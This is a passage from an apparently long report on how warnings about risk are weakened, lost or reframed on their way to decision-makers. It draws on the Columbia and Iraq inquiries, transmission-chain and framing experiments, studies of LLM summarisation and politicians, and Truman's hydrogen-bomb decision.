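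The e-mails of 22 January complicate the view of Columbia as a case of a lost caveat. Ham asked colleagues whether they could say that foam was too light ever to endanger the shuttle. Lambert Austin, who headed systems integration, began his answer with "NO" and wrote that earlier reviews had never been able to rule out a catastrophe. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert, wrote that a large enough piece could burn a hole through the skin and destroy the vehicle and crew, though he expected only a gouge across two or three tiles this time. The board concluded that the key managers "were asking the right question and admitting the danger".

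That morning a NASA manager had asked the military to start planning to photograph the wing in orbit, the one step that might have settled the question, but the agency cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did, but she never asked the Debris Assessment Team, which wanted them badly. Notes from the time record her reasoning that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". The engineers then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which was hard to do without having them. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an e-mail describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible" and showed a printed copy to a colleague, but did not send it.

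The managers knew that foam could destroy a shuttle. They seem not to have known how little the analysts could learn from the model about a piece this size, or how much the analysts distrusted their own answer without photographs. A clearer slide might have conveyed this, but it would still have been about tiles, and the foam had broken a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing.

### Iraq: a doubt that reached the president

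Readers can compare several versions of the October 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. As with swine flu, losing the caveats made the danger look bigger.

The classified assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes ran to about 90 pages. Within days, while Congress was debating whether to authorise war, the CIA published a much shorter public version. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes in the classified text became "Iraq has continued" them in the public one. The classified text included the caveat that there was "little specific information" about the chemical weapons stockpile before estimating it at 100 to 500 tons. The public version estimated a few hundred tons and kept the word "probably",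 but left out the caveat.

The agencies also disagreed about a shipment of aluminium tubes. Most thought Iraq wanted them to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's experts on enrichment, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were for conventional weapons. The public paper said only that "some" specialists took the second view, and did not identify them.

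The caveat about the tubes, at least, was dropped only after it had reached the president's one-page summary. The journalist Murray Waas reported in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (2006) that the page included the disagreement and named both dissenting departments. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President George W. Bush described the tubes as "suitable for nuclear weapons production" and did not mention the dispute.

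The presidential commission on weapons intelligence, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that Bush's daily intelligence briefs had been more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate. Their repeated headlines also gave the impression of many sources when there were few. A leader who reads one careful page in October and dozens of confident ones before and after it has been told about the doubts, but perhaps with too little emphasis. American agencies later changed their rules for wording such judgements.

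### Passing a message down a line of strangers

Psychologists can test what happens to a message when different people pass it on, whereas an inquiry cannot rerun the night of 27 January with a different manager on the telephone. In these experiments, called transmission chains, one person reads a text and tells a second person about it, who tells a third, and so on.

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how messages about risk changed as they passed along chains of ten people. The first person in each chain read about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical then common in soap, so each chain began with a small mixed briefing. The messages became shorter and less accurate as people passed them on, and the chains' accounts of the chemical grew less alike.

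Participants passed on their sense of how dangerous triclosan was better than they passed on the facts. They changed the message to fit what they already believed, which nudged the next person's judgement in the same direction. In computer simulations of this process, a group's small initial leaning, such as a tendency to worry, grew more extreme even when the original message contradicted it.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, also started with balanced information and compared topics that people dread to different degrees. Messages contained more negative statements as they passed through more people, and this effect was stronger for the more dreaded topic. People who knew more about the topic distorted the message less.

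A trial with nine press offices gives a rough idea of how often a caveat is kept in one handover, from press release to news story. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams and colleagues (2019) used 312 press releases about health research. They randomly assigned some releases to have their claims toned down to match the evidence, and others to have an explicit statement added about whether the study could show cause and effect. They then read more than 2,000 resulting news stories.

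Press offices did not always keep the changes the researchers made to their releases. When the groups are compared as the researchers assigned them, 15 percent of news stories carried a caveat in the group assigned caveats and 10 percent in the other, a difference that could be chance. When releases are compared by what they actually contained, the figures were 20 percent for those with a caveat and zero for those without. This second comparison is not properly randomized, because press offices that keep a caveat may differ from those that cut it. Still, journalists dropped most of the caveats they received and almost never added one that the press office had left out. Releases with caveats got about as much coverage as those without, so the results did not support the fear that caution reduces interest.

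### When a machine writes the summary

Officials can now use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to shorten documents. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader than the research allowed. To take an invented example, "the drug helped the 60 adults in this trial" might become "the drug helps patients".

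DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, and instructing them to be accurate did not fix the problem. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries written by people. Developers have since replaced all of these systems, so the percentages are out of date. The lasting finding is that a fluent summary can be wrong mainly because of what it leaves out, and a reader without the original cannot notice the omission.

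In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, a financial regulator, tried something closer to a government briefing. Staff and a language model, Llama 2, summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and assessors marked the summaries without knowing that a machine had written some of them. The human summaries scored 81 percent and the model's 47 percent. Assessors complained that the model's summaries missed nuance and context. Llama 2 was weak even by 2024 standards, and the trial covered only a handful of documents.

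Neither test followed a summary as far as a minister, and both mainly measured errors in general rather than lost warnings of harm. A model's summary could omit the size of a trial and still mention the side effects. Clerks also differ in what they leave out, whereas a department that uses one model for every summary may lose the same kind of caveat every time.

### Where the experiments and the inquiries disagree

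The inquiries into BSE, Challenger and Columbia describe warnings that became weaker as they moved up an organisation. In the experiments where people passed information along a chain, the warnings often became stronger. Selection bias explains part of the difference, because governments hold inquiries into disasters, which are more likely when a danger has been understated. The Iraq inquiries were held because the weapons were not there, and they found that accounts of the threat had become stronger as they were passed on.

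Moussaïd and colleagues' mechanism, in which people bend a message towards what they already think, fits both directions fairly well. At NASA in 1986 most managers thought the shuttle would fly safely, and in Washington in 2002 most analysts thought Iraq had weapons. If the mechanism applies, information is likely to be lost when it contradicts the prevailing view, whether or not it concerns risk. An organisation set on a project would lose warnings about it for the same reason that a frightened public loses reassurance. This remains a guess, because the study's volunteers had no launch schedule, no superior to please and no career to protect.

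The sources also disagree about the remedy. The Challenger commission assumed that the full facts would have stopped the launch. Jagiello and Hills tested a version of this remedy by showing the original balanced text to some people later in their chains, but it did little to undo the bias they had picked up from the previous person. Columbia's managers also got a reminder, in Austin's e-mail that afternoon, several hours after they had called off the photographs, but they did not ask for them again.

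## How hearing about benefits lowers the risk people perceive

When a warning reaches a minister intact, the minister usually has to judge it alongside the technology's benefits. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that the more useful people think a technology is, the less dangerous they tend to think it is. For example, people see vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and fairly safe, and cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as dangerous and not very useful.

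This is odd, because real risks and benefits may well rise together. People put up with dangerous things, such as cars, when they are useful enough, and governments tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Most of what stays in use is therefore either fairly safe or valuable enough to justify the danger. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) make this argument in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, though they did not measure real risks and benefits.

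In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that how people rated an activity's risks and benefits depended on how much they liked it. People tended to call activities they liked safe and useful, and those they disliked dangerous and useless. The two psychologists and their colleagues later named this the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which a person judges both risk and benefit from one overall feeling.

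But a person could give the same answers without consulting a feeling. Someone asked how risky nuclear power is might weigh its benefits against its risks and report that overall judgment instead of the risk alone. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

### Rating a technology in five seconds

People can consult a feeling faster than they can weigh pros and cons. If feelings link people's judgments of risk and benefit, that link should be stronger when people are hurried.

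The researchers asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 activities and technologies, such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants, once for risk and once for benefit. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, while a clock on the screen turned from green to red. The rest could take as long as they liked.

The researchers then calculated the correlation between each student's two sets of ratings. A correlation runs from −1, when one rating always falls as the other rises, to +1, when they always rise together. The average was −0.45 in the hurried group and −0.33 in the unhurried one, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. These figures leave out cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings would have dominated the result.

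The difference was clearer when the researchers compared students with each other on one item at a time. Among hurried students, those who thought pesticides more beneficial tended to think them less risky, with a correlation of −0.47. Among unhurried students, the correlation was only −0.07. The correlation was stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items.

Time pressure sped the students up less than the experiment's design suggests. Judging by their total times, the hurried group took about 4.4 seconds per rating and the unhurried group about 5.5. Both groups were making snap judgements, so the experiment can't show what happens when a minister spends an hour on one technology.

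### Information about one side only

The other experiment is closer to a briefing. Finucane and colleagues gave students at the University of Oregon a short text about each of three technologies, nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. (They report 213 students, but their four groups add up to 219.) One group read that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high and a fourth that the benefits were low. Everyone rated both risk and benefit out of ten, before and after reading.

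The low-risk text on nuclear power described a good safety record and federal inspectors at every plant. It mentioned no benefits, and the instructions said that benefits existed but would not be covered. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

Finucane and colleagues took this as evidence for the affect heuristic, since the text gave no reason to think nuclear power was more useful. That conclusion is a little hasty, because they had asked how beneficial each technology was "to US society as a whole", and a student could reasonably take that to mean benefit minus harm. A student who read the question that way could rate a safer technology as more beneficial without relying on feeling.

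Many students also did not react the way the averages suggest. Each student read three texts, for 657 readings in all. In half of these, the text shifted the rating it was meant to shift. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45 percent of the time, did not change 31 percent of the time and moved the opposite way 23 percent of the time. Both ratings therefore moved as the theory predicts in fewer than a quarter of all readings.

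### The replication

Two decades later, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Oregon experiment with the original texts and a much larger sample of 1,552 adults in the United States and Britain. The researchers published their analysis plan beforehand and excluded anyone who guessed the hypothesis. Three of the four kinds of text had the expected effect.

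| What people read | Expected change in the other rating | Average change, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits are high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risk rises | −0.14 |
| The risks are high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |

The low-benefit text did not make people see more danger, even though they believed it and rated the benefits considerably lower. In the original experiment, the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives had also not worked as predicted. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may be too dull to change how anyone feels. They also suggest that people may sense that a technology of little use is unlikely to be very dangerous, since somebody would have banned it if it were.

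The replication confirms that information about either risk or benefit usually changes judgements of the other, but it doesn't show that feelings are the reason. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that people may simply hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Among the American participants, who were asked about their mood, the link between perceived risk and benefit was slightly stronger in those who felt more pleasant. This is consistent with feelings playing a role, but it is weak evidence.

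For briefings, the result in the top row of the table matters more than its cause. A company executive who spends an hour on what a technology could do for the economy may make it seem less dangerous to listeners without saying anything false about risk. The effect is modest, a change of about six-tenths of a point out of ten in the risk rating. Nobody asked these participants to estimate the chance of a reactor accident, and a person could rate nuclear power as less risky after reading about its benefits and still give the same chance as before.

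Reading only about risks lowered the perceived benefit by a full point, the largest of the four changes in the table. A briefing that covers only risks may therefore leave a useful technology with less support than it deserves.

There is little evidence on how people respond to a briefing that covers both benefits and risks. Efendic and colleagues had a fifth group, of 192 people in Britain, who read about both, but they left it out of the analysis because when a text changes both ratings directly, nobody can tell how far one rating has affected the other. This was sensible for their purpose, but of all the groups, this one was in the position most like that of a minister reading a balanced memo.

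### Adding risks up or averaging them

A briefing normally lists several risks, and the reader has to combine them into one impression. Suppose that a technology has one grave risk, which a reader scores at −9, and three minor ones at −2 each. These scores are invented. A reader who adds them gets:

−9 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −15

The minor risks make the technology look worse, as they should. A reader who averages them gets:

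−15 / 4 = −3.75

With the grave risk alone, the average would have been −9. Adding three milder risks moved it closer to zero, which made the technology look much safer. Psychologists call this dilution. It also weakens a promoter's case when minor benefits are listed with a major one, since one benefit of +9 and three of +2 average only 3.75.

People need not give every item the same weight. In the general form of the averaging model, each score *s* has a weight *w*, and the impression is:

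(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If the reader gives the grave risk three times the weight of each minor one, the weighted average is (−27 − 6) / 6 = −5.5. As the weight on the grave risk grows, the average approaches −9. The model therefore predicts that emphasizing the grave risk can undo the dilution caused by the minor ones.

*The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) looked for this effect in the lists of side effects that American regulators require in drug advertising. Its six experiments included 3,059 American adults. In one, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for Cymbalta, a depression drug. Half heard the full 78-second advertisement, and half heard a 75-second version that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the full list rated the side effects as less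 severe, at 5.43 out of 7 against 5.62.

Those who heard the full list had kept listening, and they remembered more of the serious side effects, 3.18 on average compared with 2.78 for those who did not hear it. Asking a minister to repeat the main risks after a briefing may therefore not show how seriously the minister takes them, because people in this experiment recalled the dangers better and still took them less seriously.

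The difference in severity ratings appeared again with printed advertisements for other drugs. Pooled across the experiments, it was 0.285 of a standard deviation. If you picked one person from each group at random, the person given the shorter list would give the higher severity rating about 58 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

Sivanathan and Kakkar found that people who saw longer lists of side effects rated the overall risk of using a drug as lower and, in one experiment, rated the drug as safer to take, even though an extra side effect cannot make a drug safer. The answers about how serious the side effects were are weaker evidence of a mistake. People may have been describing the typical side effect, and adding a headache to the list does make the typical one milder.

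Their last experiment tested the prediction about emphasis, using an invented sleeping drug whose side effects included memory loss, severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts. Adding headache and dry mouth to the list lowered the severity rating from 5.85 to 5.52. When the researchers printed the serious effects in larger, bold red type and kept the minor ones in plain black, the rating rose to 5.84.

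So a risk annex that gives a possible loss of life the same prominence as a procurement delay may leave a minister less worried than a shorter annex without the minor risks would. Officials need not delete the minor risks, though, because the red type worked with the complete list. A risk that looks minor to the author may also matter a great deal to the minister.

It is less clear that dilution changes what people do. Sivanathan and Kakkar conclude that long lists help to sell drugs, but in the three experiments where they report the direct comparison, people given the longer list did not find the drug significantly more attractive. They base their conclusion on an indirect statistical path, in which the longer list made people perceive less severity, and those who perceived less severity liked the drug more.

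Some of the experiments used documents that mixed benefits with harms. One was a fact box that listed a drug's benefits and harms on a page, and another placed the side effects between two passages of praise. Dilution appeared in both. But both groups in each experiment saw the same benefits, so the results cannot show how much the praise itself lowered the perceived risk.

### Experiments with AI

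Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three similar experiments on AI with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants in three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read that AI might destroy humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

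The researchers tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already happening. Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but there was no such drop in a larger experiment the next month. A briefer can therefore probably raise an extreme risk without making present harms look trivial, at least to the public. No group read about benefits and risks together, and the article concentrates on the extinction headlines, so it doesn't show whether good news about AI makes people see less danger in it.

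In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress and the other stressed harm and uncertainty. When the article described the chatbot in neutral words, readers of the hopeful version trusted AI more, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The study's estimates imply that this difference almost disappeared when the article called the chatbot precise and objective, or warm and empathetic. Those descriptions seem to have reassured readers of the worrying version and added little for readers of the hopeful one.

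In a companion experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or a worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about an unrelated subject. The article had no direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot. It had a small indirect effect through fear, because the hopeful article made people less afraid and less fearful people were more trusting. In the experiment with the article alone, neither fear nor hope explained the gain in trust. If one overall feeling drives these judgements, its influence should have appeared in both experiments, though Silva Luna and colleagues warn that their samples were probably too small to detect weak effects of this kind. Both experiments also measured trust, which is related to perceived risk but not identical to it.

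The hopeful and worrying versions affected participants who scored higher on "AI competence" about as much as anyone else. These participants viewed AI more favourably whichever version they saw, partly because the measure counts a positive attitude to AI as part of competence. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites a separate finding that people who know more about AI tend to underestimate its risks. It also criticises most surveys in this field for asking how risky AI is in general without finding out which harms people have in mind. It describes a German survey of 71 uses of AI, in which the balance people saw between risk and benefit depended heavily on the use. They considered letting AI decide legal cases very risky and of little benefit to society.

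The participants in these experiments were all students or members of the public, not politicians, and they gave ratings without having a policy to decide. Hoes and Gilardi's participants could worry about extinction and biased software at the same time, but a cabinet has limited money and time for AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about which risks institutions put on their agendas or pay experts to study.

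## How framing changes politicians' choices

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how a briefer presents information or which aspects they stress. Researchers have tested for framing effects in elected politicians as well as the public.

Framing covers two practices. In gain-loss framing, the briefer describes the same outcome as either a gain or a loss, such as "200 of 600 people will be saved" or "400 of 600 people will die". A politician who changes her vote because the wording changed has learned nothing new. In emphasis framing, the briefer chooses which aspect of the subject to discuss. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, lists three prominent emphases in American debate on AI: economic, geopolitical and ethical. A politician who hears about a rival's progress instead of biased software has received different information, and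 may have a good reason to respond differently.

### The 600-lives problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students in this group, 72 percent chose the certain option.

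Another 155 students chose between the same programmes, with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78 percent chose the gamble, although the expected number of deaths is 400 under either programme, however it is described.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each additional life gained or lost affects them less than the one before. To see how this works, suppose that a person feels a gain or loss in proportion to its square root. (The square root is only an illustration.) When the text describes lives saved, the two options feel like this:

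certain: √200 ≈ 14.1  gamble: ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2

The certain option wins. When the text describes deaths, the reference point is that nobody dies, and the order reverses:

certain: −√400 = −20  gamble: ⅔ × (−√600) ≈ −16.3

People also tend to give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which pushes both choices further in the same directions.

The two versions, which Tversky and Kahneman call "effectively identical", differ slightly in ordinary English. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved.

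Prospect theory predicts that people are cautious when their options are described as gains and take more risks when the same options are described as losses. An adviser who wants a minister to take a chance on an unproven technology may therefore be more persuasive describing the decline it could prevent than the growth it could bring.

### Politicians given the same choice

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, 2017). Of these politicians, 154 answered a version of the disease problem, as did 1,557 citizens of the same countries (*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*). The political scientist James Weinberg later gave an adapted version to members of parliament (MPs) in Britain, Canada and South Africa (*Feelings of Trust, Distrust and Risky Decision-Making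 in Political Office*, 2022).

| Who answered | Chose the gamble, lives saved | Chose the gamble, lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's students | 28% | 78% |
| Citizens of Belgium, Canada and Israel | 36% | 71% |
| Politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel | 41% | 80% |
| MPs in Britain, Canada and South Africa | 12% | 58% |

In the three-country study, the wording shifted politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' choices by 35. The shift was large among politicians in Belgium and Canada but only 16 points among the 29 Israeli politicians, which could be chance in so small a group. The MPs in Weinberg's study were unusually reluctant to take risks with lives under either wording. They answered in the winter of 2020–21, after governing through a real epidemic for most of a year.

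Other studies found politicians a little steadier than their comparison groups. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2016) tested Dutch MPs (46, by Weinberg's count) and found that they departed from expected-value reasoning in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. An earlier experiment, *How politicians make decisions under risk*, also found framing effects in politicians, though their choices were more consistent than students'. The studies disagree about whether holding office makes people more or less prone to framing effects, but they agree that politicians are not immune.

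Linde and Vis also asked what politicians measure their gains and losses against, and votes seemed to matter more than policy. If that is right, a warning about lost jobs may influence a politician less than a warning about lost seats.

Weinberg's other two problems were closer to ordinary political decisions. In one, MPs decided whether to speak on television in favour of a new protest movement, after learning that their party was doing better or worse in the polls than expected. Among those whose party was ahead of expectations, 47 percent made the risky choice, compared with 55 percent of those whose party was behind. In the other, MPs voted on an economic package that their party had told them to oppose, and the figures were 33 and 38 percent. One British MP explained, "It is a whipped vote!" Neither difference was statistically significant.

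Weinberg suggests that the effect shrinks as MPs become more answerable to voters or party. But the problems also differed in their framing. The disease problem describes the same outcomes in two ways, whereas the other two changed how the present situation compared with earlier expectations. If that second kind of framing is weaker, it would produce the same pattern. Party instructions still limit how much wording can influence politicians, so a minister whose party has already taken a position on a technology has less freedom to be swayed by a briefing slide.

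In another experiment, Sheffer and colleagues asked politicians and citizens whether to extend a government loan programme that had returned less than its department had projected. The department wanted another $100 million and projected that this would recover the whole shortfall as well as the new money. Of 382 politicians, 84 percent voted for the extension, compared with 71 percent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues read this as a stronger tendency among politicians to keep investing in a failing project. One difficulty with that reading is that a bigger past loss did not increase support. Among politicians, support was 86 percent when the shortfall was $50 million and 81 percent when it was $200 million. Politicians may simply have been more willing than citizens to accept an official forecast that came with no caveat, even though the department's last forecast had been wrong.

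### How far results from the public carry over

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared how elites and the public responded to the same experiments, using 26 studies that had tested both groups. The elites included civil servants and military officers as well as politicians. After a correction for the number of tests, the two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or about 12 percent.

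Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result held up under most of their tests. But most of the experiments had no clear effect on either group. Only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public, and 30 on elites. When a text affects neither group, the two will look alike even if they would have responded differently to a more effective text.

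Among the 30 treatments that moved elites, the public responded significantly differently to 19, or 63 percent. This probably overstates the gap, because selecting treatments to which one group reacted strongly also picks up chance results. The true share is likely between 12 and 63 percent, a range too wide to be very informative. The share of significant gaps rose from 23 to 30 percent when Guntermann and Lenz excluded well-established psychological biases, so these biases seem to carry over from the public to elites better than other effects do.

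Vis and Stolwijk (*In ‘A League of Their Own?’*) described a woman who sounded like a feminist to Dutch local politicians and students, then asked how likely various statements about her were. Both groups tended to rate "a bank employee and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than one of its two parts alone, although a combination can't be more likely than either of its parts. The students made this mistake slightly more often. A briefer could exploit the same error by describing one accident in convincing detail, which can make it seem more likely than the general kind of accident it belongs to.

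Researchers have tested gain-loss framing on politicians directly, so its effect on them does not have to be inferred from studies of the public. For praise and long risk lists, the best guess is that politicians respond in the same direction as the public, but by an unknown amount.

### Emails to every state legislator

Emphasis framing is harder to study because changing what a message emphasizes also changes the information it gives. Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance research group at Purdue University, tested it outside the laboratory in late 2021. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to an online seminar that December. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random.

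Some messages told a story, such as one about the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control message gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Some of the messages about AI emphasized economic and geopolitical consequences, while others emphasized social and ethical ones.

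Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by about 30 percent compared with the control message, and expert information raised it by about as much. Legislators engaged as much with the ethical messages as with the economic ones, regardless of party. Engagement was higher in well-staffed legislatures and in states that had not yet passed any law on AI.

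The 30 percent is a relative increase. If, hypothetically, 10 in 100 legislators had engaged with the control message, 13 in 100 would have engaged with a story.

A click is also weak evidence that a legislator accepts a risk. She might open the story about Robert Williams because the danger worries her, because she doubts it, or because a constituent has asked about it, or an aide may have clicked instead. The experiment tested whether a message could get attention, which comes before understanding, belief and action. Within that limit, the result is encouraging because it gives no sign that legislators avoid warnings about ethics or need a promise of growth to take an interest.

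The finding about parties may be out of date. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) describe early American policymaking on AI as apparently bipartisan and examine how party conflict takes hold. They use a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of laws in three states.

### Ethics in the service of growth

A concern can get attention in policy documents without shaping most of what they propose. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. The documents mention ethics strikingly often, perhaps more than policy on any earlier technology did. But the events and statistics they cite are overwhelmingly about economic benefits and foreign competition, and so are most of the measures they propose, such as more research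 money, better access to data and more skilled workers.

Schiff describes the ethical concerns as layered into the older aims. For example, several harms could make people distrust AI, and the documents often recommend making it trustworthy so that consumers will adopt it. The documents keep the caveat but treat it as a condition for selling more rather than a reason to hesitate. This purpose fits harms that customers would notice, such as a leak of private data, much better than harms to people who are not customers. Fairness, inequality and human rights received less attention than privacy did.

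Schiff offers some tentative explanations. Officials can propose a technical fix for privacy, while reducing inequality might conflict with other goals and with American political values. Agencies also tend to interpret broad ethical statements using their usual methods. Documents cannot show what officials argued about in private. Layering is not always bad for safety, because a safeguard that helps sales has more defenders than one that only costs money.

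### "Can the Russians do it?"

Rivalry is perhaps the hardest framing for a warning to counter. The argument is that a rival will build the technology anyway, so refusing to build it only puts a country second. This also turns a possible gain into a threatened loss, because leaders compare each choice with a future in which the rival is ahead. Prospect theory implies that they should then be more willing to gamble, though none of these experiments on politicians tested this kind of rivalry. President Harry Truman heard the argument about the hydrogen bomb in the winter of 1949–50, and leaders heard it about AI and China in 2026.

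Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. A group of American scientists and officials, including Edward Teller, began pressing for a hydrogen bomb. Teller wanted one with 800 times the force of the bombs dropped on Japan, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. Nobody yet knew how to build one, or whether it was possible.

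At the end of October the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission met for a weekend under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They all hoped the country could avoid developing the weapon. The majority wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it, while the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge. The Nuclear Museum quotes Fermi and Rabi's view that the bomb would be "in practical effect" a weapon "almost one of genocide".

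McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, reconstructed what followed in The New York Review of Books. The bomb's supporters lobbied hard. Senator Brien McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief, and the military chiefs' paper also went straight to him. The advisory scientists kept their report secret, and Rabi later regretted leaving the lobbying to the other side. By 19 January Truman had decided that the chiefs' position "made good sense".

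On 31 January 1950, Truman received a two-page recommendation on the hydrogen bomb from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. When Lilienthal began to explain his regrets, Truman interrupted to ask, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case they had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis. The dialogue comes from Acheson's assistant, who was probably repeating what Acheson had told him.

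Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb sounded modest. *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (NonProArchive, 2023) describes a letter from the day of the decision in which Truman told Lilienthal to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), the public announcement, said only that the commission would "continue its work" until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

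Bundy thought Truman's decision was right on the evidence he had, even though making it in seven minutes looks careless. The chiefs argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb, and that American restraint would not stop the Soviets from building it. Acheson had asked Oppenheimer and another adviser, James Conant, why the Soviets would follow an American example, and their answers did not persuade him. Bundy found no sign that the Soviet government ever hesitated, and its first thermonuclear test came less than a year after the American one.

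The physicist Herbert York later disputed the chiefs' first point. He calculated that even if the Americans had waited for a Soviet test before starting, they would have had time to catch up, and their far larger stock of ordinary atomic bombs would have protected them in the meantime. Bundy accepted the physics but thought that any president who held back would have suffered very heavy political damage if the Soviets had then seemed to break through.

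Invented numbers show what the disagreement turned on. Suppose that the United States loses nothing if neither side has the bomb, 10 if both have it and 100 if only the Soviets do, and that the Soviets will certainly build it if the Americans do. Call *q* the chance that they would hold back if the Americans held back. Building costs 10, so holding back is better only if:

(1 − *q*) × 100 < 10, or *q* > 0.9

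Nobody gave Truman reason to put *q*, the chance that the Soviets would also hold back, anywhere near 90 percent. But if York was right and being second for a while would have meant a loss of only 15, holding back is better whenever *q* is above one-third. Truman asked about Soviet ability. A "no" would have settled the matter, but a "yes" left open both how likely the Soviets were to hold back and how much being second would hurt.

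Bundy complained that Truman saw only two choices, to build the hydrogen bomb or to give it up unilaterally. A third choice was for both governments to agree not to test. This would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil because, as Fermi and Rabi had pointed out, other countries could probably detect a test. Laboratory research could have continued in case of a breach. Stalin might well have refused, since the Soviets had harshly rejected an American plan for controlling atomic energy in 1946. Oppenheimer also warned that any looser plan would cause too much dissent in Washington to be ready in time.

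Truman knew that three of his five atomic energy commissioners opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, but he judged that the Soviet threat outweighed their objection. He never heard Fermi and Rabi's proposal for a test ban, and Bundy found no record that anyone had asked them to explain it further.

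## How politicians update their beliefs on good and bad news

Truman had largely made up his mind about the hydrogen bomb by the time his advisers brought him their recommendation. Most decision-makers come to a briefing with an opinion, so the effect of a warning depends on how far it shifts that opinion. Statisticians have a rule for how far new evidence should change a belief, but studies of how far it changes politicians' beliefs seem to conflict. Danish councillors often misread figures that went against their politics, while politicians in the United States and Brazil mostly moved towards the evidence.

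### A rule for changing one's mind

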